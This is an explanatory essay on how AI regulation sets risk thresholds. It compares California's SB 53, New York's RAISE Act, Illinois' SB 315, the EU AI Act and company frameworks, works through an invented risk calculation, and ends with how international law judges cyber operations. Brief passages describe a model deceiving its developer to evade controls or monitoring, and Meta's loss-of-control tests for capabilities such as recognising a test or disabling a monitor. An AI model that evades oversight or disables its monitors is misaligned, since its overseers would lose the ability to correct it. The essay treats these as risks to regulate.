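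The assumption that safeguards fail independently is also hard to defend. Two safety filters may share a blind spot, especially if a developer trained them on similar data, and an attacker who gets past one will look for a way past the other. Airline engineers mostly deal with wear and accidents, which do not adapt to the defences.

Neither companies nor governments can estimate the risk well alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about terrorists and about weaknesses in society's defences.

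Koessler and colleagues suggest improving the estimates by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. They also suggest that a company could divide a biological attack into stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and ask a different assessor about each. This would make it harder for one person to produce a conveniently low answer. But the stage probabilities are multiplied together, so errors compound. If there are five stages and every assessor's probability is half what it should be, the final figure will be 1/32 of the correct one.

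British nuclear regulators use two risk thresholds, which makes them less dependent on a single number. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In frameworks of this kind, an operator whose risk falls in between must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI regulator could also set two thresholds, and would then only need to place a model in one of three bands. In the nuclear example, the upper threshold is a hundred times the lower one, which leaves quite a lot of room for error, though perhaps not enough for AI.

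### Three states, one definition

American states have put harm thresholds into law without doing this calculation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies S but not p or T, and uses "foreseeable and material" in place of a probability.

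The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September of that year, opens with a synopsis that mentions only the deaths and the damage. But the statutory definition has another condition. The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

- providing expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
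- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore combines a harm threshold with a list, and it loses much of the coverage that supporters of harm thresholds want. If a model used in hospitals miscalculated a dose and 60 patients died in one incident, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but a wrong dose is probably not one of the three listed items. A $5 billion cyberattack carried out by a model under a criminal gang's close supervision would probably also fall outside the definition, because humans oversaw the conduct.

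According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft of the bill had a separate list of "dangerous capabilities", which included conducting or assisting in a cyberattack. It counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. Under that wording, a gang's hundred related attacks costing $20 million each would have exceeded the $1 billion threshold, but they may not under the final wording.

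Under one of SB 53's exceptions, a developer does not have to count the risk from information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere. The other source cannot be a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models), so a company cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

New York and Illinois use the same figures and the same three kinds of conduct as California's SB 53. New York's match because Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the state's RAISE Act with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, as City & State New York (2025) reported. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the earlier text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)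 calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The agreement between the three states is useful for companies, but weak evidence that the definition is right, since two of them started from California's.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Required conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Any of four "dangerous capabilities" |
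| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons, or unsupervised conduct that would be a crime |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 as enacted |
| SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 as enacted |

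The three current laws each define a harm threshold, but none forbids a developer to exceed it. Instead, they require large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which leaves the choice of capabilities to the developers.

Legislators in California and New York had previously tried to write a red line into law. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but he wanted a law informed by empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

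The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It had its own list, shown in the table, and also covered harm that another person inflicts using the model. The developer was responsible for such harm only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The rewritten act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban, according to the legislative record in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

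### Europe's definitions and OpenAI's figures

Neither of the EU AI Act's two harm concepts specifies a number of deaths. One of them, systemic risk, comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, could seriously affect areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and can spread at scale. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. It thus uses harm, capability and computation, of which computation is the easiest to check in practice.

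A serious incident has already happened, and it can be much smaller than a catastrophe as California defines it. Serious harm to one person's health can qualify, and so can a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers have no measurable standard for "serious" harm to health, and would have to work out which of many legal obligations apply before they could look for breaches.

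Gomez and colleagues criticise California's two thresholds as clear but too high. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both. They prefer the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption lasting more than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000. These work partly because banks can count their clients and losses, but psychological harm is harder to count.

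OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would reach ten times California's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's. A company could therefore apply its own threshold faithfully and still leave out a capability that the state considers catastrophic.

### Where the numbers come from

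Between July and September 2025, legislators lowered the threshold in California's bill for the number of people harmed from more than 100 to more than 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main amendments made to meet opponents' concerns, including a lower maximum penalty and the removal of independent audits, but did not include this change. The change is slightly odd because it widened the definition, while most of the other amendments narrowed the bill.

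The dollar figure stayed the same. Together, the two original figures equated one death or serious injury with $10 million in damage, and the new ones equate it with $20 million. OpenAI's much vaguer figures imply something like $100 million. California's legislators probably chose each figure separately, as a round number that sounded catastrophic, and did not intend to double the value of a life.

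Other industries are not much more systematic. Koessler and colleagues found three main methods for setting risk limits: looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying another industry, and comparing costs with benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied, which may be why many of them limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree far less about disasters. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

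Shipping regulators made one of the few serious attempts to weigh risks against benefits. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenues to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt the method would suit AI, because the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's revenue.

An arbitrary number can still make a good rule. Nobody can prove that 18 is the right voting age, but a country needs some age that people can check. The difference between 50 and 100 deaths probably matters little for biological weapons, since a pathogen that could kill 60 people could often kill many more, but it matters more for attacks on a hospital or a water supply, where the number of possible victims is limited. The gap between California's figures and OpenAI's is large enough to matter for both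 kinds of attack.

A better argument, from Koessler and colleagues, is that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear, because the public suffers if a company is wrong. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 chose their own risk thresholds.

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Department of Technology must review every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which depend on computing power and revenue. The required review does not cover the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so legislators evidently expected those figures to age slowly. That fits the claim that harm thresholds last, but the review also omits the law's three kinds of conduct, which could become outdated as quickly as any other list.

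### Whether a harm rule acts too late

A harm rule can prohibit creating a risk of harm as well as causing it. Critics object that harm rules take effect only after people have died, but this is true only of rules against causing harm. English law, for example, has separate offences of dangerous driving and causing death by dangerous driving, and police can charge a driver with dangerous driving even if the road was empty. The ban in the first version of the RAISE Act also concerned risk. It applied before a developer deployed a model, and a prosecutor would not have had to show that anyone had been harmed.

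SB 53 covers both possible and actual harm. Its duties to assess catastrophic risk concern harm that might happen, but three of the four types of "critical safety incident" that developers must report require actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. One injury is enough, so the severity required is much lower than for a catastrophic risk. The July draft counted the theft even if nobody was hurt.

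In the remaining type, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is a pre-harm trigger, meaning that it creates a duty before anyone has shown harm.

Gomez and colleagues make a good case for more of these. A developer may discover that someone has stolen its model, but it will not see any deaths that result. By the time investigators connect the two, all the harm may already have happened. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for certain diseases. For instance, a government must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. The first version of the RAISE Act took a similar approach to stolen weights, provided that the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical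 harm.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise rules that look at each incident separately. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. They judged that each image might be only moderately serious, but that the whole episode was severe or worse. California's "single incident" wording has this weakness, but a legislature could write a harm threshold that avoids it by adding up the harm over a period, as the T in a risk threshold allows, or by restoring the "course of conduct" wording from the July draft.

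The criticism that harm thresholds act too late applies to much of California's incident reporting, but not to harm thresholds in general. Acting early is harder to justify, however. A regulator who wants to stop a release must show that the risk is too high before any harm has occurred, using the same weak estimates that make AI so different from aviation. The company will have its own, lower estimate, and a court will have little basis for choosing between them.

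Koessler and colleagues accept this and suggest milder consequences until the estimates improve. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests with outside evaluators. These steps are sensible, but a limit is hardly a red line if a company may cross it after notifying someone.

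## The case for deriving capability tests from a harm limit

The third position tries to combine the other two. Society sets a limit on the harm it will accept, and experts work out how an AI system could exceed that limit and how capable a system can be before the risk is too high. Inspectors then test only for the capability. Bridge weight limits work in a similar way. An engineer calculates what load a bridge can carry with only a tiny chance of collapse, and the police then need only weigh the lorries.

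If deriving capability thresholds from a harm limit works for AI, companies no longer have to base those thresholds on a hunch about what seems dangerous, and regulators do not have to estimate the risk afresh for every release. The hard part is then the step between the limit and the threshold, which requires someone to quantify how attacks happen.

### From a harm limit to a test

Koessler and colleagues describe a three-step procedure. First, a regulator or company sets a risk threshold. Second, experts build a risk model, a map of the routes from an AI system's capabilities to the harm. Mapping every route is hardly possible for a technology with so many uses, so they suggest starting with a few important ones. Third, the experts look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. They can extrapolate trends, study near misses, and change one assumption at a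 time to see how much the result changes.

The same risk model can show which safeguards would bring the risk back down. The procedure therefore produces both a capability level and the safeguards it triggers. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide whether power plants need new requirements.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has good defences, and it can be too loose if very many people would try to cause the harm.

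Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the capability threshold without dictating it. A company might learn that its threshold allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. That exception is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company would also be tempted to use it just before a profitable release.

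### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a government will not let the release of a model add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Each year some groups attempt one, and without AI each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. As long as the probabilities are small, the permitted capability follows from a short formula:

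> permitted chance per attempt = chance without AI + (limit ÷ number of attempts)

With 10 attempts a year, the limit divided by the number of attempts is 10 in a million, so the limit allows the model to raise each group's chance from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, an elevenfold uplift. With 100 attempts, the model may add only 1 in a million, which doubles the chance.

| Attempts a year | Permitted chance per attempt, with the model | Permitted increase |
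|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 in a million | 101 times |
| 10 | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 100 | 2 in a million | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 times |

No inspector can measure a one-in-a-million chance directly, so she has to test part of the attack instead. Suppose the model helps with only one stage, a laboratory procedure that 2% of beginners complete unaided. If 10 groups a year attempt the attack, the model fails the test when it raises that success rate above 22%. If 100 groups attempt it, the model fails when the rate exceeds 4%. In a trial comparing 100 beginners who use the model with 100 who don't, she could easily tell 22 successes from 2, but a difference between 4 and 2 could be luck. A larger number of attempts therefore makes the threshold stricter and much harder to test.

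The model's release may also lead more people to try. If it raises the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the permitted chance of success per attempt falls from 11 to 5.5 in a million. The chance of success without AI is also uncertain. If it were actually 10 in a million, adding another 10 in a million would only double it, and a rule that allowed an elevenfold increase would permit ten times the intended added risk.

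The permitted capability therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Intelligence services may know of some plots, but they cannot count the ones they never discovered.

### Meta's outcomes and scenarios

Meta has come closest to this approach among the large developers, although without the arithmetic. Its 2025 framework worked from outcomes to scenarios, and from scenarios to tests. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* criticised the framework for covering only misuse by people, and for defining thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario without making clear what "uniquely" meant.

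Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a revision announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), addresses much of this. It adds loss of control to the company's list of dangers. A model now reaches the High threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Only the Critical threshold depends on whether the model uniquely enables one.

One of Meta's cyber outcomes shows how the company gets from harm to test:

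- *Outcome*: someone automatically finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
- *Scenario*: an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, at much lower cost or in much less time.
- *Capability*: the system can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.
- *Test*: the system first attempts simple security puzzles, with ten tries at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it until it has taken harder tests. It stays at High if it produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

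Like other supporters of harm thresholds, Meta expects outcomes to change less than capabilities do. Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria, which closely resemble four of OpenAI's five.

But Meta does not say how many casualties are "large-scale", how much loss is "significant", or what probability of either it would accept. It therefore derives its thresholds by argument rather than calculation, and nobody could use the framework to work out whether the pass mark for puzzles should be 75% or 60%. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it considers how to balance openness with security. This is reasonable, since a detailed scenario is partly a plan for an attack, but it means outsiders cannot check the most important part of the derivation.

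For loss of control, Meta uses the failure of a control mechanism as its outcome, such as losing the ability to evaluate a system before deployment or to monitor it in operation, and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. It does not try to list the possible harms, many of which it thinks nobody could foresee. It then looks for capabilities such as recognising a test or disabling a monitor. Nothing here can be put into a formula the way the number of terrorist groups can, and Meta has in effect gone back to listing capabilities.

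### Baselines and safety margins

A derived threshold can trigger further checks without blocking a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that developers commonly apply in sequence. A model crosses the first when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as doctoral-level skill in biology. The developer then applies the second to decide whether the model is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards. Using two thresholds makes sense because doctoral-level skill in biology will help many more medical researchers than terrorists.

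The second threshold also needs a derivation. To illustrate its standard for biological risks, Meta says it would require a model to refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of requests in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when someone uses typical methods to bypass its safeguards. An attacker using such a method could therefore get harmful help up to 60% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the help raises the chance of a successful attack, so the risk model should also include the safeguards.

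When developers count only the risk that each release adds, risk can build up across releases, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Forum thinks developers could find it hard to maintain one if their competitors adopt weaker safeguards. The Forum considers the problem unsolved.

The Forum mentions a possible source for the harm limit, Britain's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. A government that has already made this judgement for floods and pandemics could use it for AI, though it would still have to choose an acceptable probability.

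In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, try to deal with the uncertainty by recommending "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. In the example above, an official who thought there were between 10 and 100 attempts a year would plan for 100 and allow a model to at most double the chance of success. The drawback is that if the true number were 10, the rule would block models that added only slightly more than a tenth of the permitted risk.

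Their other recommendations cover much of the same procedure. Developers should compare a model with a suitable base case to decide whether it adds a "minimal" or "substantial" amount of risk. They should estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, use qualitative judgement where numbers are lacking, and set thresholds with people outside the company. For rare catastrophes, Raman and colleagues expect estimates to produce a very broad range more often than a clear line.

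They also define intolerable risk more widely than most developers do. In their first draft, they mainly considered the misuse of dangerous capabilities, but after two workshops they added harms that build up gradually, including large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. A harm limit covers such harms better than a capability threshold derived from it. A mediocre model that screens millions of job applications could discriminate as much as a highly capable one, so inspectors would have to examine how companies use the model.

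*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Koessler and colleagues do, that the choice of limit should not be left to companies. It calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds as well as check them.

### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice partly follows this approach. Measure 4.1 requires companies that sign the Code to specify criteria for judging whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and then to apply them. Under Measure 4.2, they use the result to decide whether to continue developing the model, put it on the market or use it.

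CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance. The company should release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. It chooses that level itself, but it cannot quietly relax it as a release approaches.

This fixes the order of events but does not require companies to derive their tiers from a harm limit. A company could define a tier by what a model can do and call it acceptable without stating how many deaths it would tolerate, or at what probability. The Code separately requires signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

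Tiers are also difficult to compare when each company chooses its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies' capability thresholds differ substantially, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. It warns of a race to the bottom if there are no common minimum thresholds. A shared harm limit would at least give companies the same starting point, even if their risk models led them to different tests.

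### What experts wanted in 2024

Experts seem to favor derivation, though not strongly. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) polled experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), then averaged the answers. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024, and 116 finished.

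| Type of threshold | Such thresholds should exist | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.28 | Identifying systems that need more scrutiny (0.68) |
| Capability | 1.13 | Showing when a system needs more safeguards (1.21) |
| Red line | 1.01 | Deciding when to withdraw or shut down a system (1.07) |
| Risk | 1.07 | Informing decisions about deployment (1.22) |

In this survey a red line meant a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds.

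Participants agreed more strongly that companies should base capability thresholds on threat models (1.05) than on risk thresholds (0.54). Threat models describe how a capability could lead to harm without necessarily setting an acceptable probability, so participants apparently preferred the middle step of the derivation to the step that sets a limit on risk. One likely reason is that they strongly agreed that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

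They were also more willing to stop development because of a capability than because of a risk estimate. The average was 1.27 for pausing when a system crosses a red line, and exactly zero for a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold. This favours the third position, which uses risk estimates to choose the line and a capability test to trigger the response.

Private-sector participants were much less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Companies would have to do much of the work and abide by the result, but they may also know best how little they can learn about real attacks from their evaluations.

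The survey is weak evidence about what would work. The answers are two years old, and no question covered whether thresholds were suitable at all. Jonas Schuett, its lead author, also helped write the derivation proposal, although outside researchers checked the questions for bias.

### The state of AI risk modelling

Researchers have since tried to do the calculation. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two methods. The first, from Malcolm Murray and others, divides a representative attack into steps. Modellers estimate how often people attempt the attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They base these estimates on historical data where they can, then ask experts how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each one. Computer simulations combine the estimates into a range for the expected damage per year.

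Murray's group applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across different types of attack, though for different reasons. For example, AI sometimes helped attackers work faster and sometimes let less skilled people take part.

The second method, from Jackson's own group, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The method is meant to determine whether a threat has crossed a set threshold, and the diagram can include society's defences. But a standard network cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. The number of probabilities that experts must supply can also grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex.

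People who developed both methods helped write the workshop paper, which makes its criticisms more convincing. One criticism is that risk models cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so many of their estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but a regulator setting a threshold needs to know how bad the risk could be.

Another problem is that most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and, with an AI model's help, one beginner in ten can complete each. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, 1 beginner in 100,000 will complete all five. If the same tenth succeed every time, 1 in 10 will. Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities are likely to be highly correlated across steps, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at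 hiding it. But a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters, and experts would struggle to estimate how each pair is related.

The baseline is also becoming harder to find. As attackers adopt AI for ordinary tasks, researchers will see fewer attacks carried out without it and may have to measure uplift through trials with recruited participants.

Since nobody can check the final estimates against real catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. If the risk model predicts that an AI system will double beginners' success at one step, a trial of that step can test the prediction. They also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Agreement among the models would be somewhat reassuring, though they could all leave out the same danger.

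### False precision and hidden guesses

Workshop participants worried that very detailed risk models could give a "false sense of accuracy". The worked example has this problem even though it is simple, because the permitted chance of 11 in a million depends on a guess about the number of attempts. A company that changed its guess from 100 to 10 could accept a much more dangerous model without learning anything new about that model.

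Supporters of derivation can reply that an ordinary capability threshold implicitly depends on the same guess. Suppose a company allows its model to raise an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 11 in a million, but considers it intolerable to add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. Its threshold makes sense only if there are at most about 10 attempts a year, though the company may never have considered that number. Raman and colleagues likewise observe that evaluations used to set capability thresholds can contain an implicit tolerance for risk.

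This reply is correct, but it does not prove that derived thresholds are better placed. A biologist may rightly judge that a model is too helpful without being able to say how many terrorists there are, and replacing her judgement with a calculation based on five bad estimates would make the threshold worse. The stronger argument for derivation is that other people can challenge the estimates. They can ask why the company assumed 10 attempts, whereas it is difficult to argue with a bare statement that some level of help is "significant".

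A rough derivation can also settle many cases. If the number of attempts is between 10 and 100, the permitted increase in the chance of success is between twofold and elevenfold. Wherever the true number falls in that range, a model that raises the chance fiftyfold fails and one that raises it by half passes. The uncertainty matters only for models in between, where a regulator could apply a safety margin or demand more evidence.

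A government could narrow that gap by publishing one planning figure for the number of attempts and requiring every developer to use it. The government could keep the underlying intelligence secret, and no developer could make its model pass by assuming fewer attempts.

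## How international law judges cyber operations by scale and effects

International lawyers have argued since the late 1990s over whether to define a forbidden cyber operation by its means, its target or the harm it does. The argument became urgent in April 2007, when the Estonian government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Michael Schmitt's *Cyber Operations in International Law* recounts that riots broke out, followed by massive attacks on the country's computer networks, most of them from Russian territory.

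Estonia had joined NATO three years earlier, so its allies' lawyers had to determine whether the operations were a use of force and whether they amounted to an armed attack. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, so Russia would have broken it if the operations were a use of force and somebody could prove that Russia was responsible. If they amounted to an armed attack, Article 51 entitled Estonia to defend itself by force, and NATO's own treaty obliged the allies to help. Schmitt recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium* that government lawyers throughout the alliance were unprepared.

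The Charter dates from 1945 and does not define force, but Article 41 lists interrupting telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication" among the measures that do not involve armed force. The National Academies' *Views on the Use of Force in Cyberspace* reports that the legal scholar Duncan Hollis drew attention to this wording. Read literally, it would put many cyber operations outside the Charter's ban on force, but the drafters were thinking of cut telegraph lines and can hardly have meant to permit an operation that switches off the power to a hospital.

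### Instrument, target or effects

Lawyers have proposed three ways to decide whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, takes them from the scholar Marco Roscini.

Under the instrument approach, whether an act counts as force depends on the means used, so bombing and invasion count but trade embargoes do not. Lawyers read the Charter roughly this way before computers mattered, and its drafters had rejected a Brazilian proposal to include economic coercion. In a 1999 article, Schmitt defended the approach as a useful shorthand. Governments care about consequences, but consequences are hard to measure, and weapons nearly always cause death or destruction while economic pressure seldom does. Asking whether somebody used a weapon was therefore a fairly reliable substitute for measuring the harm.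 It was imperfect because a brief border incursion counts as force and the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 does not, although the embargo probably did more damage.

Knowing that an attacker used a computer is almost no help in judging how much harm the attack did, because the same techniques can shut down a university network for an afternoon or burst an oil pipeline.

The target approach treats an operation as force if it is directed at critical national infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. The effects approach ignores both the means and the target and looks at the consequences. In their strictest forms, the three approaches give different answers to quite simple cases:

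| Operation | Instrument | Target | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile destroys a power station | Force | Force | Force |
| Code opens a dam above a town | Not force | Force | Force |
| Code starts a deadly fire in a toy factory | Not force | Not force | Force |
| Intruders enter a power company's network and change nothing | Not force | Force | Not force |

The instrument and target approaches resemble capability lists, because someone names the weapons or protected systems in advance and an official only has to check whether an operation matches an entry. Like a harm threshold, the effects approach covers targets that nobody thought to list, such as a toy factory, but it requires the official to decide how much harm is enough.

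Governments can mix the approaches. Estonia's 2021 example of a use of force is a cyber operation that targets critical infrastructure and causes or threatens to cause serious damage, injury or death.

### The Nicaragua judgment

The phrase "scale and effects" comes from a case between Nicaragua and the United States. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and funded the contras, guerrillas fighting Nicaragua's government, and attacked Nicaraguan ports and oil installations. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua, which it accused of supplying rebels in El Salvador. The International Court of Justice (1986) therefore had to decide what counts as an armed attack.

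In paragraph 191 of its judgment, the Court distinguished armed attacks, "the most grave forms of the use of force", from less grave forms. In paragraph 195, it applied this distinction to cases where a state sends armed bands across a border instead of its army. Such an operation is an armed attack if, "because of its scale and effects", it would have counted as one had regular troops carried it out. Otherwise it may be "a mere frontier incident".

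Supplying rebels with weapons did not meet this test, so the United States' claim of self-defence failed. But the Court accepted that supplying weapons could be a use of force, and it held that the United States had used force by arming and training the contras. Merely funding them was an unlawful intervention but not a use of force.

The judgment therefore leaves two thresholds. A use of force is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as self-defence or Security Council authorisation. Only an armed attack gives the victim a right to respond with force. Operations that fall between the two thresholds break the Charter but leave the victim with milder responses, such as proportionate countermeasures.

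The United States treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack that can justify self-defence, provided that the response is necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, a study of how states interpret the law on resorting to force, found no other government that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations.

The Court gave no number of soldiers or deaths for either threshold. Ten years later, in an opinion on nuclear weapons, it added that the Charter's rules apply to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". That made a strict instrument approach difficult to defend, and it gave lawyers a basis for applying the Charter to cyber operations.

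### Eight factors

Comparing a cyber operation with what troops might have done works well when code derails a train, but helps much less when nothing breaks. Schmitt's 1999 article, published eight years before the cyberattacks on Estonia, offered a method for cases where nothing breaks. Schmitt kept the UN Charter's distinction between armed force and economic pressure, listed six features that usually separate the two, and used them to judge which one a cyber operation's consequences more closely resemble.

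In 2009 the centre in Tallinn recruited a group of experts, with Schmitt as director, to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Their *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (NATO CCDCOE, 2013) contains 95 rules. The group adopted Schmitt's six factors and added seven more, including military character and state involvement. Schmitt's six and those two match the eight factors that the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard published in 2022. Most of the definitions below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024).

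- *Severity*: how much the operation harms people or property, and how far it affects critical national interests. Physical harm can be enough by itself, while minor inconvenience never is.
- *Immediacy*: how soon the consequences appear. Harm that develops slowly gives governments time to settle the dispute or prevent the worst of it.
- *Directness*: how closely the operation is linked to the consequences. A bomb destroys a building without help, but an embargo causes hunger only in combination with many other things.
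- *Invasiveness*: how far the operation penetrates the other state, and how secure the system was. Spying is often very invasive, but that does not make it force.
- *Measurability*: how easily people can identify and count the consequences.
- *Military character*: how closely the operation is connected with armed forces or military activity.
- *State involvement*: how deeply a state took part, on a scale from carrying out the operation itself to having some marginal role.
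- *Presumptive legality*: whether acts of this kind are normally lawful. International law generally permits whatever it does not forbid, including propaganda, espionage and most economic pressure, whereas violence needs a special justification.

The experts also added the political climate, whether the operation suggests that military force will follow, the attacker's identity and record of cyber operations, and the nature of the target. Their list therefore keeps the target approach as one consideration among many, and in a way it also keeps the instrument approach, by including military character.

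Severity is the only factor that can settle a case by itself. The experts gave the other factors no fixed weights, so two lawyers can agree about every factor and still reach different conclusions about an operation. The experts offered the factors as a prediction of what governments would consider when judging an operation, not as legal criteria.

Schmitt illustrated the method with two cases. In the first, attackers disable an air traffic control system in bad weather and an airliner crashes. This is force because people die soon afterwards and would probably have lived if the system had worked. In the second, attackers disrupt a university network to slow down military research. This is not force because nobody is physically harmed, and any effect on a future battlefield depends on whether the researchers can recover their data and whether others are doing the same work.

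### Tallinn Manual Rules 69 and 71

The experts also borrowed the phrase "scale and effects" from the Court, which had used it only to identify armed attacks. They reasoned that, because every armed attack is also a use of force, the same test could identify less grave uses of force. The results are Rules 69 and 71 in the manual's second edition (2017), which correspond to Rules 11 and 13 in the first.

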